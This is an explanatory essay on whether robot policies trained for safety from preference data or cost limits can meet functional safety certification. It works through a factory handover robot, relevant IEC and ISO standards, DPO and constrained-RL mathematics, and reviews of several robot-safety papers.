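# Can Safety Learned from Preference Data Meet Functional Safety Certification for Robots?

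## What certification asks for and why learned behaviour is a difficult case

Functional safety certification is the process by which the maker of a machine shows, usually to an independent assessor, that the systems meant to protect people from it will work when needed. Suppose a factory wants a wheeled robot with one arm to fetch parts from a rack and bring them to a worker at a bench. The robot is driven by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a verbal instruction ("bring me the long bracket") and outputs movements of the wheels, arm and gripper. Engineers call a learned function that maps observations and instructions to actions a policy. Nobody programmed the path the arm follows. The factory wants to run the robot without a fence, with the worker's hands a few centimetres from the gripper several hundred times a shift.

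Before certifying the robot, an assessor would want a list of the ways it can hurt someone at this bench, with these parts. Each danger needs a measure to address it. Where that measure depends on electronics or software, the assessor would look for a written statement of what they must do, how fast and how reliably. The assessor would then look for evidence that includes reliability figures for the hardware, records of how the software was developed, and results of tests on the finished installation. A log of ten thousand handovers without an injury is also evidence about the robot, but it is not one of these documents.

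### Functional safety, safety functions and safe states

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives the usual definition of functional safety, which is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. A sensor in a motor's windings that cuts the current before the motor overheats is an example. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input. On the bench robot, a laser scanner that stops the wheels when a leg comes too near provides functional safety, while foam padding on the arm does not.

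That stop is a safety function: a specified action that keeps a machine in a safe state, or brings it to one, when a given hazard threatens. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts for cleaning. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. The braking action and these two limits together specify the safety function.

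A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, based on how bad the injury would be (an amputated hand or just a bruise) and how often someone lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). The IEC calls this dependability safety integrity. It covers everything the function needs to work, which here means the interlock, circuit, motor and brake together. Engineers grade it in four safety integrity levels (SILs) under the standard IEC 61508, or in five performance levels (PLs), a to e, under ISO 13849-1.

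A safety function for the bench robot might require that when any part of a person comes within a stated distance of the moving arm, drive power is removed and the arm comes to rest within a stated time. Anyone can check this with a test dummy and a stopwatch. "Be careful around the worker's hands" is not yet a safety function, even if the robot does it well, because it specifies no distance or stopping time to test.

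The definitions part of the IEC 61508 series, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. For most factory machines, that means standing still with the power off. But IEC adds that in some situations a safe state exists only while something keeps controlling the equipment, and the bench robot can get into such a situation. If it stops while holding a heavy casting above the worker's forearm, the gripper has to keep gripping. If it stops with the worker's wrist pinned against the bench, staying still injures the worker.

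### Random and systematic failure

Engineers treat random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance in a physical part, such as a relay contact welding shut or a capacitor drying out. Engineers cannot predict when a particular relay will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate by testing enough of them, then add a second channel or a self-test to make dangerous failures rarer. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, data or software. The mistake is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Adding an identical second channel helps little because it contains the same mistake.

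IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot generally be quantified. Instead, a developer who has met all the standard's requirements for a specified safety function may treat the target failure rate as achieved. The requirements that deal with systematic faults are based on experience and judgement from industrial practice. The failure rate on a programmable device's certificate therefore depends partly on a calculation about its parts and partly on a judgement about how people worked on it.

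Nearly everything that can go wrong inside a learned policy is systematic. The weights of a network do not wear out, although the computer that runs them does. If the arm hits a gloved hand because the training data never showed grey gloves against a grey bench, it will tend to do so again when the gloves and bench look like that. Some policies sample their actions, so the same scene can produce a good movement one time and a bad one the next. The cause of the bad movement is still in the training, even though it looks like chance, and a spare computer with the same weights would have the same fault.

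In 2005 the IEC already described ordinary programmable systems as usually so complex that nobody can, in practice, determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. Engineers handle this by relying on the specification and the development record, which let them trace a piece of safety software back to a written requirement that others can read. The weights of a VLA model cannot be traced to requirements in this way, and this is more of an obstacle than the model's size.

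### The standards an assessor would use

The introduction to ISO 13849-1 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023) divides machinery safety standards into three types. Type A standards give basic concepts for all machinery. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. Type C standards cover a particular machine and take precedence where they differ from the other two.

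ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery*, is the type A standard and provides the vocabulary and method for assessing and reducing risk. The designer first tries to remove a hazard by design, then adds guards and protective devices, and finally warns the user about the remaining risk. Functional safety applies at the second step, and only where the protective measure relies on a control system. The published edition dates from 2010. DIN, the German standards institute, released a draft successor, *Safety of machinery* (2026), for comment until 14 September 2026.

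IEC 61508 is the parent standard for functional safety in every industry. It follows an electronic safety system from first concept to decommissioning, and committees in particular industries derive their own standards from it. Machine builders mostly work with two narrower documents:

- ISO 13849-1 gives a method for designing and evaluating the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions. The rest of the controller is out of its scope. ISO drew most of the content from stationary factory machines and did not consider whether mobile machinery has requirements of its own, which a robot on wheels may well have.
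- IEC 62061 covers similar ground within the IEC 61508 framework. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), last amended in March 2026, leaves out the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems. The developer of a safety camera with its own processor therefore has to go back to the parent standard, and so, presumably, would anyone who wanted to put a neural network in that position.

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the type C standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision made explicit the functional safety requirements that the old text had only implied. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics*, is for robot makers and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Its safety functions include emergency and protective stops, monitoring of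 speed limits, monitoring of the separation between robot and person, and limits on power and force. Each depends on something a device can register, such as a pressed button, a distance, a speed or a force.

Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* is for integrators, the firms that build a robot into a workplace. Both parts apply only where the public has no access. The bench robot counts as an industrial robot because the definition includes an arm on a mobile platform, but both parts exclude the hazards created when the robot drives around, so the assessor needs another standard for those.

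In Part 2, ISO explains that a robot arm cannot be judged apart from its work, because the sources of hazard are often unique to each application and the risk varies with the programs and the use. For example, handling a small hot bolt is dangerous, while handling a large box of paper tissues is not. The integrator of a conventional robot knows what it will pick up, but the integrator of the bench robot does not, because that robot picks up whatever the worker names. Factories buy VLA models so that the workpiece and the surroundings can change. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, a robot's movements are predictable if both stay constant, and any change to either can alter them.

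### Certified components, certified robots and assessed installations

IEC writes standards but leaves it to independent certification bodies to attest that products meet them. Browne (2026), an engineer at one such company, Intertek, writes in *How Effective Implementation Supports Safer Workplaces and more Reliable Robotic Systems* that validation under ISO 13849 typically involves functional tests, analysis of the control logic, simulated faults where feasible, and a record of what the engineers tested and why. For some products, EU law also requires a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess whether a product meets legal requirements. In the United States, OSHA lists the robot standards as consensus guidance, not as its own regulations.

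"Certified" on a brochure can therefore mean several things. One is that an assessor has found a component, such as a light barrier, safety relay or enabling switch, to meet a stated level for its own function. A laser scanner's function is to detect an object inside a set field and switch an output. Its certificate does not cover how large that field must be at a particular bench.

A certified robot is an arm and controller whose built-in safety functions an assessor has examined. What the arm will hold and how close it will work to people are still undecided. Universal Robots' *Declaration of Incorporation* describes the company's arms as partly completed machines under the EU's Machinery Directive, so they cannot carry the CE mark, the maker's sign of conformity with European law. The company issues a declaration of incorporation instead. The integrator adds the gripper, the workpieces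 and an intended use, then evaluates the whole and signs the declaration of conformity. HSENI, the health and safety regulator in Northern Ireland, divides responsibility in the same way. Whoever builds a partly completed machine into a final one is responsible for incorporating it safely, but not for the aspects of design covered by that machine's declaration.

The assessed installation is what matters to the worker. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the standard because only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. ISO defines the application to include the task program, which the VLA model replaces in the bench robot. The integrator therefore has to sign for the model as part of the whole installation, and may be a small firm that had no part in training it.

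### Preference training and the two forms of the question

Preference training is one way to make such a model behave well. An evaluator, either a person or another model, compares two recordings of a robot doing the same task and picks the better one. For example, the evaluator might prefer an arm that waited for a worker's hand to leave the tray over one that reached past it. After many such choices, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make preferred behaviour more likely. Some developers also collect judgements of danger and turn them into a cost signal, a number that marks how unsafe a state or action is. Training keeps this number low while rewarding progress on the task. Preference training is attractive because people can recognise a careless handover long before they can write a rule against it. However, it only changes the robot's tendencies, so developers would have to obtain a stopping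 distance or a failure rate by other means.

Whether safety learned from preference data can meet functional safety certification depends on whether the learned policy is part of a system that carries out safety functions. The IEC allows either a separate system or the machine's control system to carry out these functions. If the control system does so, it becomes a safety-related system and has to meet the requirements for one.

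A maker could instead propose the learned policy itself as the safety function. In that version the bench robot has no scanner. Its cameras detect the worker's hand, the VLA model slows the arm or draws it back, and the maker relies on this behaviour to protect the worker. The cameras, the processor, the weights and the training behind them then all become safety-related. As with a conventional safety controller, the maker has to show what the learned part does, under which conditions, within what time, and how rarely it fails.

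Alternatively, the policy could work underneath a conventional safety function. A scanner and a safety controller watch the space around the arm and cut the drive power when someone comes too close, whatever movement the policy has commanded. The IEC defines safety-related systems by designation. Other systems on the machine may help to keep people safe, but the designated ones must reduce the risk to a tolerable level without relying on the others. The assessor therefore examines the scanner and its controller, and the safety argument does not depend on the policy, however safely it has been trained to behave.

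In practice, a scanner that stops the arm whenever a hand is near will stop it at every handover, because the robot has to approach a hand to pass an object. A scanner that allows handovers at low speed and force will not stop the robot from placing a hot bolt in a person's open palm.

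## How a robot learns safe behaviour from preference data

Preference training starts from a policy that can already do the task, if clumsily. For the bench robot, engineers would record people steering the arm through a few hundred handovers and train the VLA model to imitate them. Imitation teaches the model to complete a handover, but not which of two completed handovers was more careful. Preference training adds that information. In the original method, developers first fit a reward to the evaluator's choices, then adjust the policy to earn more of that reward.

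### From recordings to a reward

A rollout is one recorded run of the policy. It contains what the cameras captured and what the arm did at each time step. The evaluator usually compares short segments of rollouts rather than whole ones, and may rate two segments as equally good.

Fair comparisons are harder to collect from a robot than from a chatbot, because both attempts should start from the same situation. A chatbot can answer the same question twice, but after a robot knocks a bracket off a bench, nobody can return the worker, bracket and arm to exactly where they were. A simulator can, which may be one reason so much of this research happens in simulation. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by not using pairs. A person watched the robot and took over when it was about to fail. The researchers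 labelled the ten steps before each takeover undesirable and the other steps desirable, then trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on those labels. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, but measured task success, not safety.

Once the comparisons exist, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each time step a number. The score R of a segment is the sum of its numbers. To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

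P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(A) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), so the prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose that in segment A the arm waits until the worker's hand has left the tray, and in segment B it reaches past the hand. If A scores 6 and B scores 2, the gap is 4 and exp(−4) is about 0.018, so the model predicts that an evaluator will prefer A 98.2% of the time. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%.

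Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the evaluators' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. If the evaluator chose A in the example, the penalty is 0.018. If the evaluator chose B, it is 4.0, and the algorithm makes a large change to the network to bring the two scores closer together.

### Why comparisons set no threshold

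Adding 100 to both scores gives A 106 and B 102, but the gap is still 4, so the prediction is still 98.2%. Subtracting 7 from the original scores gives −1 and −5, and the same prediction. More comparisons cannot show which set of scores is right, because all of these sets fit any comparison result equally well.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general result for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the response. For a robot, the prompt corresponds to the scene and the instruction. If evaluators only compare handovers that begin in the same scene, the scores can shift by a different amount in each scene, so a 6 at the parts rack might not mean the same as a 6 at the bench.

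By convention, developers often shift the scores so that they average zero over the data. A positive score then means that a recording is better than average. If every recording shows a dangerous handover, a positive score means only that the handover is less dangerous than average.

To certify a robot, an assessor needs to know whether a handover is safe enough, but a comparison only establishes which of two handovers is safer. An evaluator who watches two clips of the arm striking a wrist will pick the lighter blow, and that choice is recorded in the same form as a choice between two harmless clips. A safety threshold has to come from somewhere else, such as a judgement that a particular clip is unacceptable, or a measured force or distance.

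### From a reward to a policy

In the original version of the method, the policy then practises, usually in a simulator. The reward model scores what it does, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring movements more likely. The reward model is only reliable for behaviour similar to the recordings it learned from, so developers also charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point, which they call the reference policy. The algorithm maximises

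expected reward − β × (distance between the policy and the reference policy)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and β sets the price of drifting.

The exact solution to this problem is an ideal policy that gives each movement its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier can be very small, but it is never zero for a finite score. Suppose the reference policy reaches past the worker's hand in 1% of handovers and waits in the other 99%. If waiting scores 4 points higher and β is 1, the ideal policy still reaches past the hand about once in 5,400 handovers, or once every 18 shifts at 300 handovers a shift. A larger score gap or a smaller β makes this rarer. These figures hold only if the scores are right for that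 bench and training has found the ideal policy.

Rafailov and colleagues realised that the solution can also be read in reverse. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy reveals the reward for which it would be best, apart from a constant for each scene. In the Bradley-Terry formula that constant cancels, for the same reason that comparisons fix no zero. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly. For a pair in which the evaluator preferred A to B, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

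loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) )

averaged over all pairs. Here π(A) is the probability of A under the policy in training, π_ref(A) is its probability under the reference policy, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Before training, the two policies are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.693. If an update doubles the probability of waiting for the hand and halves the probability of reaching past it, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

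The loss depends on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it would also fall if both movements became less likely, as long as B's probability dropped faster. The lost probability would then go to movements that no evaluator had compared.

According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), leaving out the reward model makes training much simpler to implement and more stable. Many VLA models for robots divide each movement into numbered steps and predict the numbers as a language model predicts words. This causes a problem that chatbots don't have, because the loss treats steps 41 and 42 like two unrelated words, even though they may be almost the same movement. Xia and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each example according to how far the predicted movement was from the recorded one.

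### Two attempts to train safety from preferences

*A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses Safe-Align, a relative of DPO. The agent is a language model that writes plans for household tasks as lists of commands, such as "find food" and "grab food", but does not control any motors. The hazards are those a plan can create, such as leaving the stove on after cooking or pouring cleaner straight onto the floor, where someone may slip.

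The preferred plan in each training pair came from an existing collection of household activities. To create the rejected plan, the researchers prompted a language model to make the preferred plan unsafe. They then checked the results by hand and replaced any that contained no hazard. Although the data has the form of preferences, the labels reflect how each plan was made rather than a person's choice between the two.

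Safe-Align gives less weight to the opening commands that both plans share, because the mistake usually comes later. It also requires a minimum gap between the two plans' scores. This minimum applies only to the difference between the scores, so it isn't a safety threshold, and adding a constant to both scores still changes nothing.

In VirtualHome, a household simulator, a model based on Llama-3-8B produced safe plans 87.9% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 96.5% of the time with Safe-Align. On the researchers' own set of 2,027 hazard-prone tasks, the share rose from 79.1% to 86.0%, which leaves about one plan in seven unsafe. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 8.55 to 15.22 percentage points, but that gain is over agents based on GPT-4 and counts only plans that completed the task. A program judged safety by looking up each action and each object's final state in a table of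 hazards, so it counted any danger missing from the table as safe.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons made by people. The task is a car-racing game in which the car should stay off the grass and avoid potholes and other cars. The researchers first used recordings of earlier drives to train a world model, a network that predicts the next image from the current one and the driver's action. A person then drove inside this learned simulator for a few minutes and made mistakes on purpose, without hurting anyone.

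The evaluator next saw pairs of clips from those drives and judged whether each clip was safe. Only if both were safe did the evaluator say which was better. In an example setting, a safe clip paired with an unsafe one gets a label of 1, and the better of two safe clips gets 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of about 1.1 matches a label of 0.75, but no finite gap matches a label of 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the safe and unsafe clips' scores. With several hazards, the evaluator names the worst one present, and the developers can give a collision more weight than a pothole.

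In tests with real users, all in the game, the researchers found that these justifications can make driving significantly safer but sometimes worsen performance or another kind of safety. They also offer a proof that the fitted reward puts safety before other goals. The proof shows that safety answers influence the reward model more while its predictions are still uncertain, but it does not establish a limit on how often the car leaves the road.

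This is the only system described here that trains safe behaviour on human comparisons in the strict sense. It also collects absolute judgements that a clip is unsafe, which are more useful to an assessor than comparisons. But most of that information is lost when the judgements are turned into preference labels, because two unsafe clips get a label of 0.5, the same as two safe clips that the evaluator likes equally. When the car drives, its controller generates many random sequences of actions, predicts the reward for each and carries out the start of the best one. It does this even if every sequence ends in a crash, because there is no minimum score a sequence must reach. An assessor would learn more from the evaluator's original yes and no answers than from the reward fitted to them.

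### Training against a cost limit

Another family of methods keeps danger apart from the reward, as a cost signal with its own limit. In this constrained form, training looks for the policy that solves

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where "expected" means averaged over many runs, and costs late in a run usually count slightly less than early ones. The number d is the allowance for unsafe behaviour, so this method does have a threshold.

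Searching only among policies that respect the limit is difficult, so developers turn the limit into a penalty of adjustable weight λ. This is the Lagrangian version:

maximise expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with d. If the cost is above d, the algorithm raises λ, which penalises unsafe actions more heavily. If the cost is below d, it lowers λ, though never below zero, and the task reward counts for more.

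The best-known use of this on a VLA model comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*. The costs are hand-written, and the method uses no preference data at all. The researchers defined five kinds of unsafe event:

- The robot gets stuck or keeps colliding in a tight corner.
- It hits something that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- It damages fragile objects near the one it is handling.
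- It makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- It touches dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

A program checks for these events and assigns a cost of 1 to each violation. None of the five rules is about touching a person.

The robot trained in simulated homes, drawn from 150,000 generated layouts, where it had to find objects, pick them up or do both. The researchers set the limit, d, at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier policy trained for task success alone. FLaRe's cost on the navigation task was 11.6, so the limit there is about 2.3. With the step size in the paper, a measured cost of 12 would raise λ by about 0.34 in one update. The limit is a sensible engineering target, but it was set as an improvement over FLaRe and not derived from the amount of harm that people in those homes could tolerate.

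The average cost per run fell from 12.4 to 1.9 in navigation, from 7.1 to 0.4 in picking up objects, and from 43.4 to 8.1 in the combined task. Summed across the three tasks, this is the 83.58% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. Task success rose slightly. Training with the same method in simple one-room scenes without the risky layouts gave a navigation cost of 5.0 instead of 1.9. Much of the improvement therefore depends on which hazards the robot meets in training.

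Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the policy avoids dangers for which it had no rule. They had GPT-4 suggest five new kinds of unsafe event, such as bumping into walls or making any object fall, and the policy's cost on these was 0.5, against 11.1 for FLaRe. But the original rules had already flagged 95% to 100% of the same incidents, so few, if any, were dangers without a rule. The researchers also showed the policy picking up objects and avoiding obstacles on a physical two-armed robot, but they published only videos of this and no figures.

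### What a limit on an average allows

Suppose the bench robot's limit is an average of 0.1 per handover, and each time step in which the arm presses on a person counts as 1. A policy that presses for one step in every tenth handover meets this limit, and so does a policy that performs 999 perfect handovers and then pins the worker's wrist to the bench for 100 steps in the thousandth. Both average 0.1, so the optimisation treats them as equally acceptable.

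The average also covers only the scenes in the training simulator, and because every violation counts as 1, it does not reflect how severe each one was. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require weighting violations by severity, but say they counted them equally because severity depends so much on the setting.

The researchers also looked beyond the average cost. In their test set, no run of the trained policy had a cost above 10, and its worst run had one thirty-fifth the cost of FLaRe's worst. This is better evidence than a mean, but the result did not hold when the researchers altered the colours in the combined task. The average cost rose to 15.3, so some runs must have gone above 10.

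*VLSA* (2025) raises the related objection that reinforcement learning typically treats safety as a soft objective, which the policy can trade against reward. Even after training, the robot's behaviour still depends on a model's probabilistic outputs. The paper proposes a different kind of protection, a filter that corrects actions while the robot runs.

In *SafeDojo* (2026), researchers at Peking University and elsewhere measured how far meeting a limit in training carries over to a robot's behaviour. They trained a network to predict the probability of contact at each step, using 1,500 simulated runs per group of tasks, half of them with collisions. Its predictions served as the cost signal, which therefore came from collision labels rather than preferences. The policy trained in a learned video simulator, with a limit of 0.2 on the average predicted cost of the 16 riskiest steps.

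At the chosen stopping point, the predicted cost was 0.101, well within the limit. According to the paper, this does not establish that the policy satisfies the original constraint in deployment. In the main simulated test, the policy completed 64.5% of tasks, but only 53.25% without touching an obstacle. SafeVLA, retrained for the paper, completed 45.0% without contact. In a test with obstacles in new positions, the two methods were nearly level, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On a real arm, the new policy completed 70% of its runs without contact, in a small number of trials across five tasks.

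### Scoring the worst moment instead of the average

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) starts from the weakness of averages. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an idea from control theory that rates a situation by the worst moment that will follow if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. A car doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall already has a negative rating, even though it has not hit anything, because no driver could prevent the crash.

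Computing such ratings requires a safety margin for every camera image, positive when the scene is safe and negative when it is not. Tayal and Nambi get it from a vision-language model, which scores each image between 0 and 1 on a fixed set of questions. Two of their navigation tasks use five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room is left to manoeuvre. Each score has a weight chosen by hand. A statistical fit then converts the weighted sum into a margin, using one label per run for whether anything unsafe happened.

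A model assigns these scores, and that one label anchors them by giving the margin a zero point, which comparisons cannot do. Nobody compares two runs, so this is not preference data in the strict sense either.

Another network, the safety critic, learns the worst-moment rating from these margins. When the critic rates the policy's intended action as safe, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training moves the policy towards actions with a better rating, regardless of the task. The critic does not run on the finished robot.

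The researchers compared the result with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, with 200 runs in each, and used no physical robot.

| Environment | Average safety cost, SafeVLA | Average safety cost, ShieldVLA | Reduction | ShieldVLA runs that reached the goal without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, seen from above | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% | 32% |
| Wheeled robot, indoor navigation | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% | 54% |
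| Household robot, navigation | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% | 68% |
| Household robot, fetching | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% | 49% |
| Robot arm, reaching past an obstacle | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% | 45% |

The paper reports an average reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in its results average 47%, and the summed cost falls by 55%. All three figures show a clear improvement on SafeVLA, and more runs succeeded in every environment. Even in the best environment, however, about a third of runs ended in a violation or failed to reach the goal.

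The last column also shows how much the success rate depends on how success is defined. Zhang and colleagues counted every run that reached its target and reported that SafeVLA succeeded in 86.5% of navigation runs. Tayal and Nambi counted only runs without a violation and measured 59% for the same method and task.

Their scoring model is weak just before contact, when a warning would be most useful. On images from that moment, the best version scored 0.61 at separating safe frames from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing the model's scores with a plain collision signal cut the safety cost by more than half for the wheeled robot and the arm, but both then reached their goals far less often. Tayal and Nambi describe their safety claims as empirical rather than formal, and note that the policy learns the safety boundary implied by the scoring questions,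 which may differ from the real one.

### What an assessor could inspect

All of these methods leave a good deal of material behind. Depending on the method, an assessor could ask the developer for:

- The comparison data, meaning the segments, the evaluators' answers, any separate judgements of "safe" or "unsafe", and the instructions the evaluators followed. From these an assessor can see who or what did the judging, which hazards appear and how often.
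- The cost rules. SafeVLA's rule for corners, for example, counts the reachable and unreachable points on the map within a set radius, and reports a violation if the robot has collided and the ratio is below a set value. An engineer can read this and check it against a list of hazards.
- The scoring questions, their weights, the calibration figures, and the name and version of the model that answered.
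- The reward model, cost predictor or safety critic, which an assessor can try out on new recordings. SafeDojo's contact predictor scored between 0.91 and 0.97 on held-out simulated data, on the same scale from guessing to perfect. After DPO there is no separate reward model, but an assessor who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can calculate the implied reward, up to the usual constant.
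- The cost limit d with the reasons for choosing it, the training settings, and a log of how the cost and λ changed during training.
- The training scenes and simulator settings, which show what the policy had a chance to learn from.
- Test results for every single run, so that the assessor can count the runs with any violation and look at the worst ones.
- The final weights, which identify exactly which policy the developer tested.

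## From hazard analysis to a safety requirement

An assessor who has a robot's training data and cost rules still needs a list of hazards to check them against. Under ISO 12100, the designer draws up this list before choosing any protection. They set the limits of the machine, identify the hazards within those limits, estimate the risk from each one and reduce any risk that is too high. The designer then repeats the assessment, because an added guard or sensor can create a new hazard.

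### The bench robot's hazards

A machine's limits specify who will use it, for what, where and for how long. For the bench robot, they might be trained adult workers, one bench, one rack, parts of up to 4 kg and 300 handovers a shift. They also have to cover foreseeable misuse, such as a worker tugging at a part before the gripper lets go. The bench robot's limits are hard to write because it fetches whatever the worker names. Unless the integrator restricts it to a list of parts, its limits include requests such as "bring me something to clean this with" and every bottle it can reach.

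Finding the hazards is mostly human work. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), analysts often rely on reasoning, expert knowledge and checklists, and may add structured methods that use diagrams and guide words to prompt questions. ISO (2025) provides a list of significant hazards in an annex to Part 1 of its industrial robot standard, which gives the designer a starting point. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends that each hazard record include who or what could come to harm, the triggering conditions, the signals a system could observe and the severity. Five entries for the bench robot could look like this:

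| Hazard | What triggers it | Possible harm to the worker | Signal a device could use | First measure to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing by the arm | The gripper traps a hand against the bench | Crushed fingers | Force on the arm | Leave a gap too wide to trap a hand |
| Impact by the base | The robot reverses into someone's legs | Bruises, or a fracture from a fall | Distance to the nearest leg | Lower the top speed |
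| Dropped load | The gripper opens early or loses power | Broken toes | Grip force | Use a gripper that stays closed without power |
| Sharp part presented to a hand | The robot grips a bracket by its smooth end and offers the cut edge | Deep cut | None from a scanner or force sensor | Smooth the edges before the parts go on the rack |
| Wrong container fetched | The worker asks for coolant and gets solvent in a similar bottle | Burns, or a fire near hot metal | A barcode, if the bottle has one | Keep solvents off the rack |

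ISO 12100 requires the designer to consider safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users. If the hazard is the robot handing over the wrong container, taking the solvent off the rack is safe design, a barcode reader that blocks the handover is a safeguard, and a notice telling workers to read the label is information. The designer cannot skip to the notice just because it is cheapest. Taking the solvent away works whatever the policy does, so it needs no evidence about training. But each such restriction removes some of the flexibility for which the factory bought a VLA model.

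### From a risk estimate to a written function

Suppose the integrator cannot leave a wide gap under the gripper, because the worker has to take parts at bench height. Protection against crushing then depends on the control system, and the integrator needs a required performance level for it. ISO 13849-1 provides a risk graph, a decision tree with three questions:

- **How severe is the injury?** A crushed finger may never recover fully, so the answer is "serious" (S2) rather than "slight" (S1).
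- **How often is someone exposed?** With 300 handovers in an eight-hour shift, a hand is near the gripper every 96 seconds. The standard's guidance draws the line at about once every 15 minutes, so the answer is "frequent" (F2) rather than "seldom" (F1).
- **Can the person avoid the harm?** If the arm moves slowly, a trained worker can see it coming and pull back. The answer is "possible under certain conditions" (P1) rather than "scarcely possible" (P2).

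S2, F2 and P1 lead to PL d, the second-highest level. With P2 as the last answer, the result would be PL e.

The P1 answer holds only while the arm moves slowly. If it is slow just because evaluators preferred slow handovers, a single fast movement takes away the worker's chance to pull back. The integrator can enforce a speed limit separately, but that limit is then a safety function too. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Part 2 of ISO 10218 sets a default of PL d for reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s) and for a protective stop, and PL c for an emergency stop. A designer may choose another level, but this requires a more comprehensive risk assessment and more paperwork.

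PL d corresponds to a band of hourly failure rates, but an assessor also needs to know exactly what must happen at that level. With figures chosen only for illustration, the function could read:

- **Trigger:** The force of the arm or gripper against an outside object exceeds 100 N while the gripper is within 300 mm of the bench.
- **Reaction:** The safety controller stops the arm, then backs it away along the path it came by until the force is below 20 N.
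- **Time limit:** The arm stops within 0.1 seconds of the trigger, and the force falls below 20 N within 0.5 seconds.
- **Safe state:** The arm stands still with its brakes on, and the gripper keeps hold of the part. The arm restarts only after someone presses a reset button.
- **Required level:** PL d for the whole chain from the force sensor to the brakes.

In a real installation, the force figures would come from the contact limits in Part 2. IBF Solutions explains that these limits differ for a clamped body part and one that can move away, and that they are set as pressure for sharp edges and as force for broad surfaces. The specification does not mention the policy, and an engineer can test the function by putting a force gauge under the gripper and driving the arm down onto it.

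### Harm without a fault

The sharp part and the wrong container are harder to turn into a function like this, because in both cases the worker can get hurt even when the arm moves to the right place with the right speed and force.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, meaning hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design or its performance is not good enough for the situation. For example, a working emergency braking camera might fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box. The standard does not apply to factory robots, but the idea suits learned policies. A VLA model that offers the cut edge of a bracket has computed exactly what its weights determine. An engineer could also call this a systematic failure under IEC 61508. Checking the sensors, wiring and processor for faults will not find it.

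System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards, including those that arise when no component fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the need for it with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. Although no component had failed, the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

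In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, called hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it leaves the dangerous condition undefined. "The robot makes an unsafe handover" is a poor description of a hazard. "A part is above the worker's feet and neither the gripper nor the worker is holding it" is better, and inverting it gives the constraint that the gripper or the worker must always be holding the part.

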